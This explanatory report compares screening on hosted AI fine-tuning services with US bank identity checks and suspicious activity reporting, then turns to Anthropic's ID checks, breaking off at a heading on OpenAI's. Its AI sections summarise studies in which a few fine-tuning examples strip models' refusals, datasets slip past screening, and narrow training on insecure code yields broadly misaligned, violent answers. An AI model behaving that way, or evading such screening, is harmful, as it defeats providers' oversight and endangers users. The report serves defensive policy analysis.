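# Screening customers and training jobs on hosted fine-tuning services

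## How hosted fine-tuning works and what can go wrong

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A company might use it to make a general-purpose language model write in the tone of its support staff or produce invoices in a fixed format. Companies that lack the hardware or engineers for this can use a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains the model on its own computers.

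Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training, the part of its original training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Some customers may want this, while others cause it without intending to or noticing. A provider that wants to prevent either has to decide what to check and when, much as a bank checks customers when they open an account and then monitors their payments.

OpenAI is leaving the hosted fine-tuning business. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July, and from 6 January 2027 no organisation will be able to start a new job. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a guide for startups from October 2026, presents adapting a model as one of the basic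 options. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) marks the first anniversary of a service that lets customers write their own training code. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers training for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

### One training job, from sign-up to use

A shop with six employees that sells bicycle parts online might want a model to answer its customers' emails. Someone at the shop first opens an account. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, this requires a subscription, a project and a user role with the right permissions, according to Bolli's (2026) walkthrough for the OpenAI model GPT-4.1.

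The shop then builds its dataset from old emails. Each line of the file holds one example conversation, with a customer's question and the reply the shop would like the model to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones, so the shop may be able to finish the dataset in an afternoon.

After uploading the file, the shop creates a training job, which is a request to fine-tune one model on one dataset. Training takes minutes or hours, depending on the size of the file. When it finishes, the service returns an identifier for the tuned model. The shop's website includes that identifier in its requests, so a customer who asks about brake pads gets an answer in the shop's style. OpenAI also saves usable snapshots from the last three passes through the data, so one job can leave the provider with more than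 one model to worry about.

The tuned model normally stays on the provider's servers. For its hosted deployments, Microsoft reserves each tuned model for the customer who ordered it but does not let the customer download it. Every question to the shop's model therefore passes through Microsoft's computers.

### Four places to check

A provider can intervene at four points in this sequence:

- **The customer**, at sign-up. The provider can establish who owns the shop and whether the business is real. This gives it somebody to hold responsible, but no information about what is in the file.
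- **The dataset**, before training starts. Dataset screening means looking through the uploaded examples for forbidden content. It covers what the examples contain, which is a different matter from what they will do to the model.
- **The tuned model**, before release. A post-training gate is a test that the model must pass before the customer may use it, for instance a few hundred harmful requests that it ought to refuse. The result holds for the requests in the test and less surely for others.
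- **Its use**, once the model is live. Here the provider can see actual behaviour, but only after the fact, and only by examining messages that the shop's own customers wrote.

How well any of these checks works in practice depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags by mistake. The base rate is the share of all jobs that are harmful, which depends on the customers and not on the check. If harmful jobs are rare, even a check that seldom makes mistakes will mostly flag honest customers, because there are so many more of them. The detection rate is the hardest of the three to learn from experience, because a provider cannot count the harmful jobs it never noticed.

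All three numbers depend on what counts as a harmful job. If the bicycle shop's innocent emails produce a model that will explain how to commit fraud, a check for bad intentions should let the job through, but a check for dangerous models should stop it.

### Why training on new examples weakens refusals

A language model's behaviour sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning looks for a change to those weights that makes the answers in the customer's file more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the training minimises

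$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where θ stands for the original weights, Δθ for the change, and m for the number of examples. Each example consists of standing instructions s, a user's message u and the desired answer a. The sum runs over the customer's examples and nothing else. No term in it rewards the model for still refusing to help with a bomb, so if a change to the weights improves the emails and damages the refusals, the training will make that change.

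The reason the two conflict so often is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One is forgetting, in which new training overwrites old training. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training a model on helpful answers makes it less likely to refuse. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, gives a more mechanical explanation: safety behaviour occupies a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and the updates for ordinary tasks interfere with it. But it also cites work that found safety and ability do not separate so neatly.

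Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on two collections of harmless questions with human-written answers. For comparison, they also trained it on the same questions with answers the model had written itself, and this lowered its safety far less. The fine-tuning process was the same in both runs, so most of the harm seems to come from the new content, which is what the customer is paying for.

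### The customer who intends harm

The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before training to 88.8% after. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

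None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had lost a general tendency to refuse. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team, concludes that the training removes guardrails and exposes existing behaviour rather than teaching anything new.

OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not flag any of the 100 harmful examples in the largest version of the experiment. GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst score when asked to grade them, so a more careful check would have caught them. But another set of ten examples passed every data check the researchers tried, including grading by GPT-4, and fine-tuning on them raised the rate of harmful answers to 87.3%.

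These figures are historical. Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publishing them, and OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The public cannot repeat the test on OpenAI's newest models because OpenAI never offered them for public fine-tuning. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1, from April 2025, as the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public service would tune. Evidence about "current" models therefore mostly concerns GPT-4.1, the older GPT-4o and open-weight models, some of them very large.

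### The honest customer whose model stops refusing

Qi and colleagues also tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of harmless everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The Llama model's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate sabotage, but a customer training on harmless data has no reason to look for them. Qi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of developers who build a chatbot for high-school students, trust the original safety training, and never test whether it still works after fine-tuning.

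Later studies mostly agree that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues put 440 unsafe requests to tuned versions of two small open-weight models and found a substantial increase in harmful answers in every combination of model and dataset. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard training on school maths problems weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B considerably, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input.

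Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Three of the medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe, while UltraMedical consistently became safer.

There is also some reason to doubt the exact sizes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, that automated graders judge such text unreliably, and that a different benchmark can lead to a different conclusion. Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one training run with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests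 with one seed and 82% with another. A provider therefore has to test each model, rather than approve a dataset once and assume that every model trained on it will behave alike.

Two of the four checks are nearly useless in the bicycle shop's case. The owner would rightly pass any identity check, and the shop's emails would pass any dataset screening because they contain nothing to find. Only testing the tuned model or monitoring its behavior in use would show that something had gone wrong.

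A provider can also try to limit the damage during training. Qi and colleagues mixed refusal examples into the Alpaca data, and 250 of them lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 did not lower it further, leaving it at 22.1%, still about four times the model's rate before fine-tuning.

### Narrow training that spreads

Besides removing a model's refusals, fine-tuning can make it misbehave even when nobody asks for something harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears on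 prompts outside the subject of the training, and is a real change in behaviour rather than just a loss of ability.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The version the researchers had trained on sound code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one they had trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

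How often this happens depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that they had picked out, but only 6% of the time on a list of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the eight questions on newer models, which they tuned through OpenAI's service and through Tinker. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned ones:

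| Model | Before tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code degraded GPT-4.1 the most, but sound code did not degrade it at all, so fine-tuning alone did not cause that model's decline. The two Qwen models got somewhat worse even when trained on sound code. OpenAI's service ran the insecure-code jobs and returned working models.

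The effect depends on how the flawed code is presented as well as on the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment from the original work in which researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model seems to learn something about what sort of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user. The same paper identifies a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to this character and exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the misbehaviour. Costa and Vicente think this explanation is incomplete, and report that the tuned models also become worse at keeping different characters apart. According to Nature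 Asia's summary of the work of Betley and colleagues, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among twelve open-weight models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The Qwen models in the table are also above that size. This isn't a strict threshold, since Betley and colleagues saw the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but the pattern suggests that small models are a poor guide to how a provider's largest ones will behave.

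An honest customer could plausibly run into this. A software firm's archive may be full of old security holes, and Costa and Vicente produced milder versions of the same disturbance by training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The researchers used deliberately bad datasets, though, and a real firm's records would be mixed, so the risk for an ordinary customer is hard to quantify. The experiments do show that a customer's good intentions don't prevent this, because the model learns from the examples regardless of why they were uploaded.

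A provider's one advantage here is that it controls the training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task first and become misaligned later. In five of the seven training runs that produced misaligned models, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, where they could not inspect the intermediate stages, training with much smaller adjustments removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. When they repeated the experiment with medical data, early stopping avoided the resulting untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

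## Bank identity checks and suspicious activity reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks in the United States to help the government look for criminals among their customers. Banks must keep records on their customers and report certain transactions. The law is mainly aimed at money laundering, which usually means moving the proceeds of crime until they look like honest income. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects the reports and gives investigators access to them.

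Know your customer (KYC) is a bank's duty to establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. The bank then monitors the account's transactions and, if something looks criminal, files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN.

### Opening an account

If the bicycle-parts shop wanted a business account, the bank would start with its customer identification program. The regulation, available in the online eCFR, requires the bank to collect at least a name, an address and an identification number before opening the account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. The bank must then check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. A criminal can pass these checks with a genuine driving licence, and FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* warns that such a program does not by itself meet a bank's other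 duties, such as reporting suspicious activity.

A criminal can also hide behind a company, so FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, meaning everyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who runs it. FinCEN issued the rule in 2016, and banks have had to follow it since May 2018.

Congress later wanted companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN as well, but FinCEN has mostly abandoned this. A final rule of August 2026 permanently exempts US companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered in the US still have to report, and only their non-US owners. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned that the exemptions leave gaps that shell companies could exploit, and recommended looking for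 ways to close them. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Investigators now depend more on bank records to find out who owns a US company.

The bank also has to learn what the account is for. According to the FFIEC, the council US bank regulators use to coordinate their inspections, a bank must understand each customer relationship well enough to build a risk profile and keep that profile up to date. The shop might explain that it sells online, takes card payments and buys from suppliers in Taiwan. The bank would then expect many small payments in, a few large ones out and almost no cash.

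Banks typically turn the profile into a rating such as low, medium or high. The shop would probably get a low rating and few further questions. A money-transfer company with customers in a dozen countries would probably get a high rating. The bank would then ask for more evidence about its owners and the source of its money, and review the account more often. Banks call this enhanced due diligence.

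### From an alert to a report

Once the account is open, bank staff usually look at it closely because of an alert. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, lists employees, law enforcement inquiries and monitoring software among the sources of alerts. The software compares transactions with fixed rules or with the activity the bank expects from that customer. Under the manual, examiners check whether the filter settings are reasonable, whether somebody independent has validated the programming and who can change it.

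An analyst then checks the account's history for an innocent explanation. If there doesn't seem to be one, the bank decides whether to file a SAR. According to FinCEN's (2025) answers to common questions, a bank must file if the activity involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for example, the customer designed it to evade a reporting requirement. The bank does not have to prove a crime. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Filing does not in itself freeze the money or close the account.

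The word "suspicious" in "suspicious activity report" (SAR) is deliberately vague. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) that the US introduced the SAR in 1996 because criminals knew the fixed reporting rules and could work around them. Without a precise definition of suspicion, launderers cannot be sure what will trigger a report, and banks have to keep learning how laundering works.

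### Five deposits below $10,000

Under the best-known fixed rule, a bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that the bank has to add up the day's transactions across times, locations and accounts, so using several branches doesn't avoid the report.

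Some customers respond by spreading a large sum over several days. US law calls this structuring, and it is illegal whenever the purpose is to avoid the report. Suppose that the owner of the bicycle shop made these deposits:

| Business day | Branch | Account | Cash deposit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main Street | Shop | $9,200 | $9,200 |
| 3 | Station | Shop | $8,700 | $17,900 |
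| 4 | Main Street | Owner's own | $9,400 | $27,300 |
| 7 | Harbour | Shop | $9,100 | $36,400 |
| 9 | Station | Owner's own | $8,900 | $45,300 |

No single day's deposits exceed $10,000, so the bank files no currency transaction report. Each teller accepts a plausible sum from a known customer. The pattern appears only when the bank adds up the deposits over two weeks and across both accounts. It can do this because its identity checks showed that the same person controls both. The checks let the bank connect transactions that would otherwise look unrelated, though they don't establish whether the owner is honest.

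Even then, the pattern doesn't prove that the customer is avoiding the report, since a busy café might really take about $9,000 in cash every few days. In its 2025 answers, FinCEN told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, and that the bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the report. The customer's risk profile helps the bank judge this, because $45,300 in cash would be unexpected for an online shop but not for a busy café.

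A provider that judges each training job separately has much the same problem as the tellers. If a customer spread a harmful dataset over several jobs, each job might look harmless, and the provider would have to link the jobs to the customer to notice the harmful dataset.

If the owner used several banks, none of them would have the full table. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 addresses this by allowing registered institutions to share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) counted 48,223 SARs that mentioned such sharing, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted more than 65,480, from a pool of over 7,200 registered institutions. The later count is only about 1.4% of all SARs, so banks seem to do most of their detecting alone.

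Investigators who already have a suspect can use section 314(a) to ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for the suspect. In fiscal year 2025, investigators made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people or companies and received 64,259 positive responses.

### What the bank may tell the customer

A bank may not tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, a disclosure could warn suspects, make banks reluctant to report and endanger the people who file.

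The bank may still discuss the underlying facts. It could tell the shop's owner that it is concerned about the five deposits, ask where the cash came from, and explain that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. The owner might well guess that a SAR exists, but the regulators do not count that as a disclosure. They issued the statement because commenters had asked how banks could be open with customers without breaking the secrecy rule. The statement does not change the law, but Morrison Foerster reads it as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming.

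Secrecy harms people who have done nothing wrong, because they cannot correct a report they don't know about. Most people who are falsely reported would never find out, but Takáts mentions a well-publicised case in which Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was falsely reported for money laundering.

Under section 5318(g)(3) of Title 31 of the US Code, a bank and its employees are not liable to a customer for filing a suspicious activity report or for not telling the customer about it. Without this protection, banks might hesitate to report anyone who could afford a lawyer. But with it, a bank that files a mistaken report loses little more than the time spent writing it.

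A fine-tuning provider that rejects a training job has no such secrecy rule to follow, but it has a similar problem, because a detailed explanation would help dishonest customers get around the check as well as helping honest ones fix their datasets.

### 4.8 million reports a year

According to FinCEN, financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2025. SAR filings were up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also reports a rise, but gives a lower count of 4.1 million SARs for 2025, a little over half of them from banks and credit unions. The difference between a fiscal and a calendar year seems too small to explain the gap.

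Much less is known about how many SARs investigators use. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases, so FinCEN receives little information about either. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of cash transaction reports through FinCEN's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises another GAO study. This figure probably understates the use of cash transaction reports, because some agencies search the data through their own systems, which accounted for 61.4 million of 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025.

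The same GAO study shows the effect of not adjusting a fixed reporting threshold for inflation. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and would have risen to $72,880 by 2023 if adjusted. An adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014.

The reporting system looks far better when measured by the share of investigations that involve bank reports. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, searched bank reports in 94% of its cases in fiscal year 2025. Of the investigations it recommended for prosecution from 2023 to 2025, 88.6% had at least one report connected with the main suspect. The FBI linked reports to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

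A report connected to a case didn't necessarily lead to it, however. An inquiry from investigators can prompt a bank to look at a customer and file a SAR, so some of these reports may be a result of the investigation. Of the investigations the IRS opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a bank report, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR, so roughly one new investigation in ten began with a SAR. This suggests that investigators more often use SARs to look up information for existing cases than to find new ones, though a tenth of all new cases is still a substantial contribution.

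More than 85% of federal law enforcement offices had direct access to FinCEN's database, but only 54% of state offices and 1% of local ones did, according to a 2020 GAO study reported in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Banks get little idea of which reports were useful, and without knowing that, they have no good way to adjust their filters. In GAO's 2019 study *Bank Secrecy Act*, industry representatives described SARs as labour-intensive and asked for more feedback.

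FinCEN's annual review counts reports but not alerts, so it cannot show what share of alerts never lead to a report. A fine-tuning provider would most want to know that share, because it determines how many human reviewers the provider needs. FinCEN's review also omits the total cost to banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that costs varied from bank to bank, and regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) noted the heavier burden on small banks. According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), FinCEN credits deregulation with $10 billion in savings, but that estimate does not include the costs that remain.

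### Why heavy fines can make reports less useful

Takáts offers an explanation for why banks file so many reports. His model has one transaction, one bank and the government. The transaction is money laundering with probability α. The bank can pay to inspect it, and the inspection gives the right answer with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs c.

The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how worried the bank was. It uses this information to decide how hard to investigate. If the government later prosecutes the transaction as money laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine F. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

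Now consider a transaction that looked fine on inspection. The probability that it is money laundering anyway is

$$\beta_0 = \frac{\alpha(1-\delta)}{\alpha+\delta-2\alpha\delta}$$

Let I₀ be the probability that the government uncovers the truth about a transaction the bank did not report. The bank will report even this clean-looking transaction if the fine it can expect is greater than the cost of filing:

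$$\beta_0 \, I_0 \, F > c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 transactions is money laundering, the bank's inspections are right 90% of the time, a report costs $100 to file, and the government uncovers 1 in 10 unreported cases. With a moderate fine for unreported laundering, the bank reports only transactions that look suspicious. Out of 10,000 transactions, it files 1,080 reports, 90 of which concern real laundering. Once the fine passes about $890,000, reporting all 10,000 transactions costs the bank less than risking the fine. The government then receives reports of all 100 real cases, ten more than before, but also 8,910 more reports of legitimate transactions, and it can no longer use the reports to decide which transactions to investigate.

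Fines that are too low don't work either, because the bank has no reason to inspect anything. In the model, prosecutions first rise as fines increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts concludes that fines should go down if money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more vigorously, which already increases the bank's risk of a fine. He also concludes that technology that makes reports cheaper to file can make the problem worse. He suggests lower fines, a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines, and a fee for each report, which the authorities could return to the industry as a whole.

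His evidence ran up to 2004. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks' filings grew rapidly. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. In 2005, FinCEN complained about "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they seemed suspicious.

This fits the model but doesn't establish it, because prosecutions can fall for many reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The model also simplifies how fines work. Regulators mostly punish banks for failing to run a proper monitoring system, and only indirectly for missing a particular transaction.

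Better evidence from Italy points partly the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones, so some pressure seems to make banks look harder. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate fines help and only excessive ones do harm. However, it means that a rise in reports does not by itself show that banks are reporting indiscriminately.

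The incentive he describes isn't specific to banks. If a government fined AI companies for every dangerous fine-tuned model they missed, and the companies lost almost nothing by rejecting an honest customer, they would have a similar reason to flag far too many jobs.

### What FinCEN changed in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN has recently tried to reduce the pressure on banks to file and document everything. In 2000 it suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat this as a duty to review the customer separately after each SAR. In October 2025 FinCEN clarified that no such duty exists and confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file. If clearing a customer takes as much paperwork as reporting one, a cautious bank may as well report. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements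 via Four New FAQs*, described regulators as inundated with unnecessary SARs, including defensive ones.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger reform, under which banks would shift attention and resources from lower-risk customers to higher-risk ones. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), if a bank had set up a proper program, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. This limit on enforcement resembles Takáts's fine-free period for banks that report well. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction, as JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) points out. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described them as proposals.

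FinCEN still imposes large civil penalties, which totalled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. The government can also lower a reporting threshold where it sees a particular risk. Until March 2027, businesses such as money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

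FinCEN's latest proposal, from 17 November 2026, would make permanent an exemption that spares banks from identifying a company's beneficial owners again each time the company opens another account. In *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), WilmerHale welcomes this because repeatedly asking the same customer for the same information has little value. But the proposal would also confirm that banks may use these checks, which were introduced to fight money laundering, to ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Banks could also no longer accept an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. WilmerHale warns that Congress, states or a future administration may examine how banks justified the immigration and work questions and whether the answers went to immigration enforcement.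 Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

### Customers who cost too much to check

A bank that doubts a customer can also stop serving them. The industry calls it de-risking when banks drop a whole category of customers instead of assessing each one. A small money-transfer company, for example, might bring in $5,000 a year in fees but need $8,000 worth of extra checks, so the bank would lose money by assessing it even if the company were honest.

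Banks routinely file SARs on cannabis businesses, for example, because federal law prohibits these businesses even though many states allow them. About 13% of these reports record that the bank has ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*. This is a share of reports, not customers, since a bank can file many reports about a business it keeps. Another 80% or so note only that a transaction involved a cannabis business, without identifying anything suspicious about it, and the banks themselves don't regard these reports as warnings.

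De-risking can also work against the purpose of the system, because a customer who loses an account may turn to cash or to a company that checks its customers less, leaving investigators with fewer records to search. Congress recognised this tension in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which sets a goal of extending financial services to people who lack them while keeping criminals out.

The Trump administration has treated de-risking as a fairness issue. After an August 2025 executive order, three banking regulators adopted rules that stop them from pushing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, or solely for being in a lawful but unpopular business. The rules restrict the regulators, but they don't make it profitable for a bank to keep a customer whose checks cost more than the account earns. The proposal to spend less effort on lower-risk customers might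 help more, but it would only help customers the bank already considers low-risk, and de-risking mostly affects the others.

### How much criminal money the system stops

Ronald Pol, who researches whether anti-money-laundering policies work, thinks the whole approach has failed. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020) he estimates that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide and costs businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), which quotes the amounts behind these estimates, authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, and compliance costs more than $300 billion. In an article for interest.co.nz, Pol cites a 2011 United Nations estimate that put the success rate at 0.2%.

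These numbers are very rough. Pol describes the data as poorly validated and his findings as not definitive. The total amount of criminal money is especially uncertain. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) gives the usual range of 2% to 5% of world GDP and concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced money laundering. But Takáts cited the same range from a 1998 speech. Laundering may have kept pace with the world economy for almost thirty years, or people may have kept repeating an old estimate. Even if Pol's estimate is ten times too low, the authorities are recovering only 1%.

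A more serious objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure, because it leaves out any crimes the checks deter and any proceeds they make harder to spend. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the amount they handle, which gives this objection some indirect support. Criminals would be unlikely to pay that if they could simply take their cash to a bank, so laundering appears to cost them far more than confiscation does. However, the fee goes to other criminals, and nobody knows how much lower it would be under cheaper rules.

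Pol responds that the burden of proof lies with the system's defenders. He argues that they have had thirty years to set a measurable goal for reducing crime, but have instead counted activities such as arrests and seizures. He also told RNZ (2018) that he had found no material difference in intercepted criminal money between Britain, which applied the rules to lawyers and accountants, and Australia, which did not. Suzanne Snively of Transparency International replied that it was unrealistic to expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that the changes had at least raised awareness of corruption. Even if they did, greater awareness is a modest benefit for such an expensive policy.

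The stronger defence of the reports is that investigators use them. From 2023 to 2025, IRS cases connected with bank reports had a 98% conviction rate. In a survey of about 1,400 users of FinCEN's database, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's value. It's hard to believe that so many investigators would search useless records. But without a comparison, these figures don't show how many of the convictions would have happened without the reports, or whether investigators would have done just as well with a tenth as many.

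In FinCEN's program for victims of online fraud, by contrast, the victim or the victim's bank has already identified the bad payment. In fiscal year 2025, people reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to the program. Its partners froze $182.2 million, about half, and returned $95.5 million of that to the victims.

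## Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use identity checks to control access to their models. They ask only some customers for identification and decide for themselves when to ask, whereas a US bank must identify every customer who opens an account. A proposed US rule would require cloud providers to run identity checks. Neither company mentions fine-tuning when describing its checks, so the checks are better evidence of what a fine-tuning provider could learn about its customers than of any existing barrier to a training job.

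### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic introduced its identity check in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users can be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The company doesn't list the capabilities. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, adds that signs of someone reselling Claude, or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, can trigger a check, and that Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

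To pass Anthropic's check, the user needs a physical, unexpired, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects scans, screenshots, digital licences and student cards. It may also ask for a live selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. The selfie is meant to stop people from using a stranger's passport or holding a picture of a face up to the camera.

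An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, so a leak at Persona could expose them. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance when it reviews an appeal, but doesn't keep copies.

A user whose photo is blurry can try again several times and then ask for help, and a banned user can appeal. In June, Anthropic listed four reasons it might ban a user after verification: repeated violations of its usage policy, violations of its terms of service, creating an account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. By August, its help page gave only violations of the policy or the terms as examples. By then, Anthropic had also begun verifying organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address, a registration number and the ID of the person applying.

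### OpenAI's two kinds of verification

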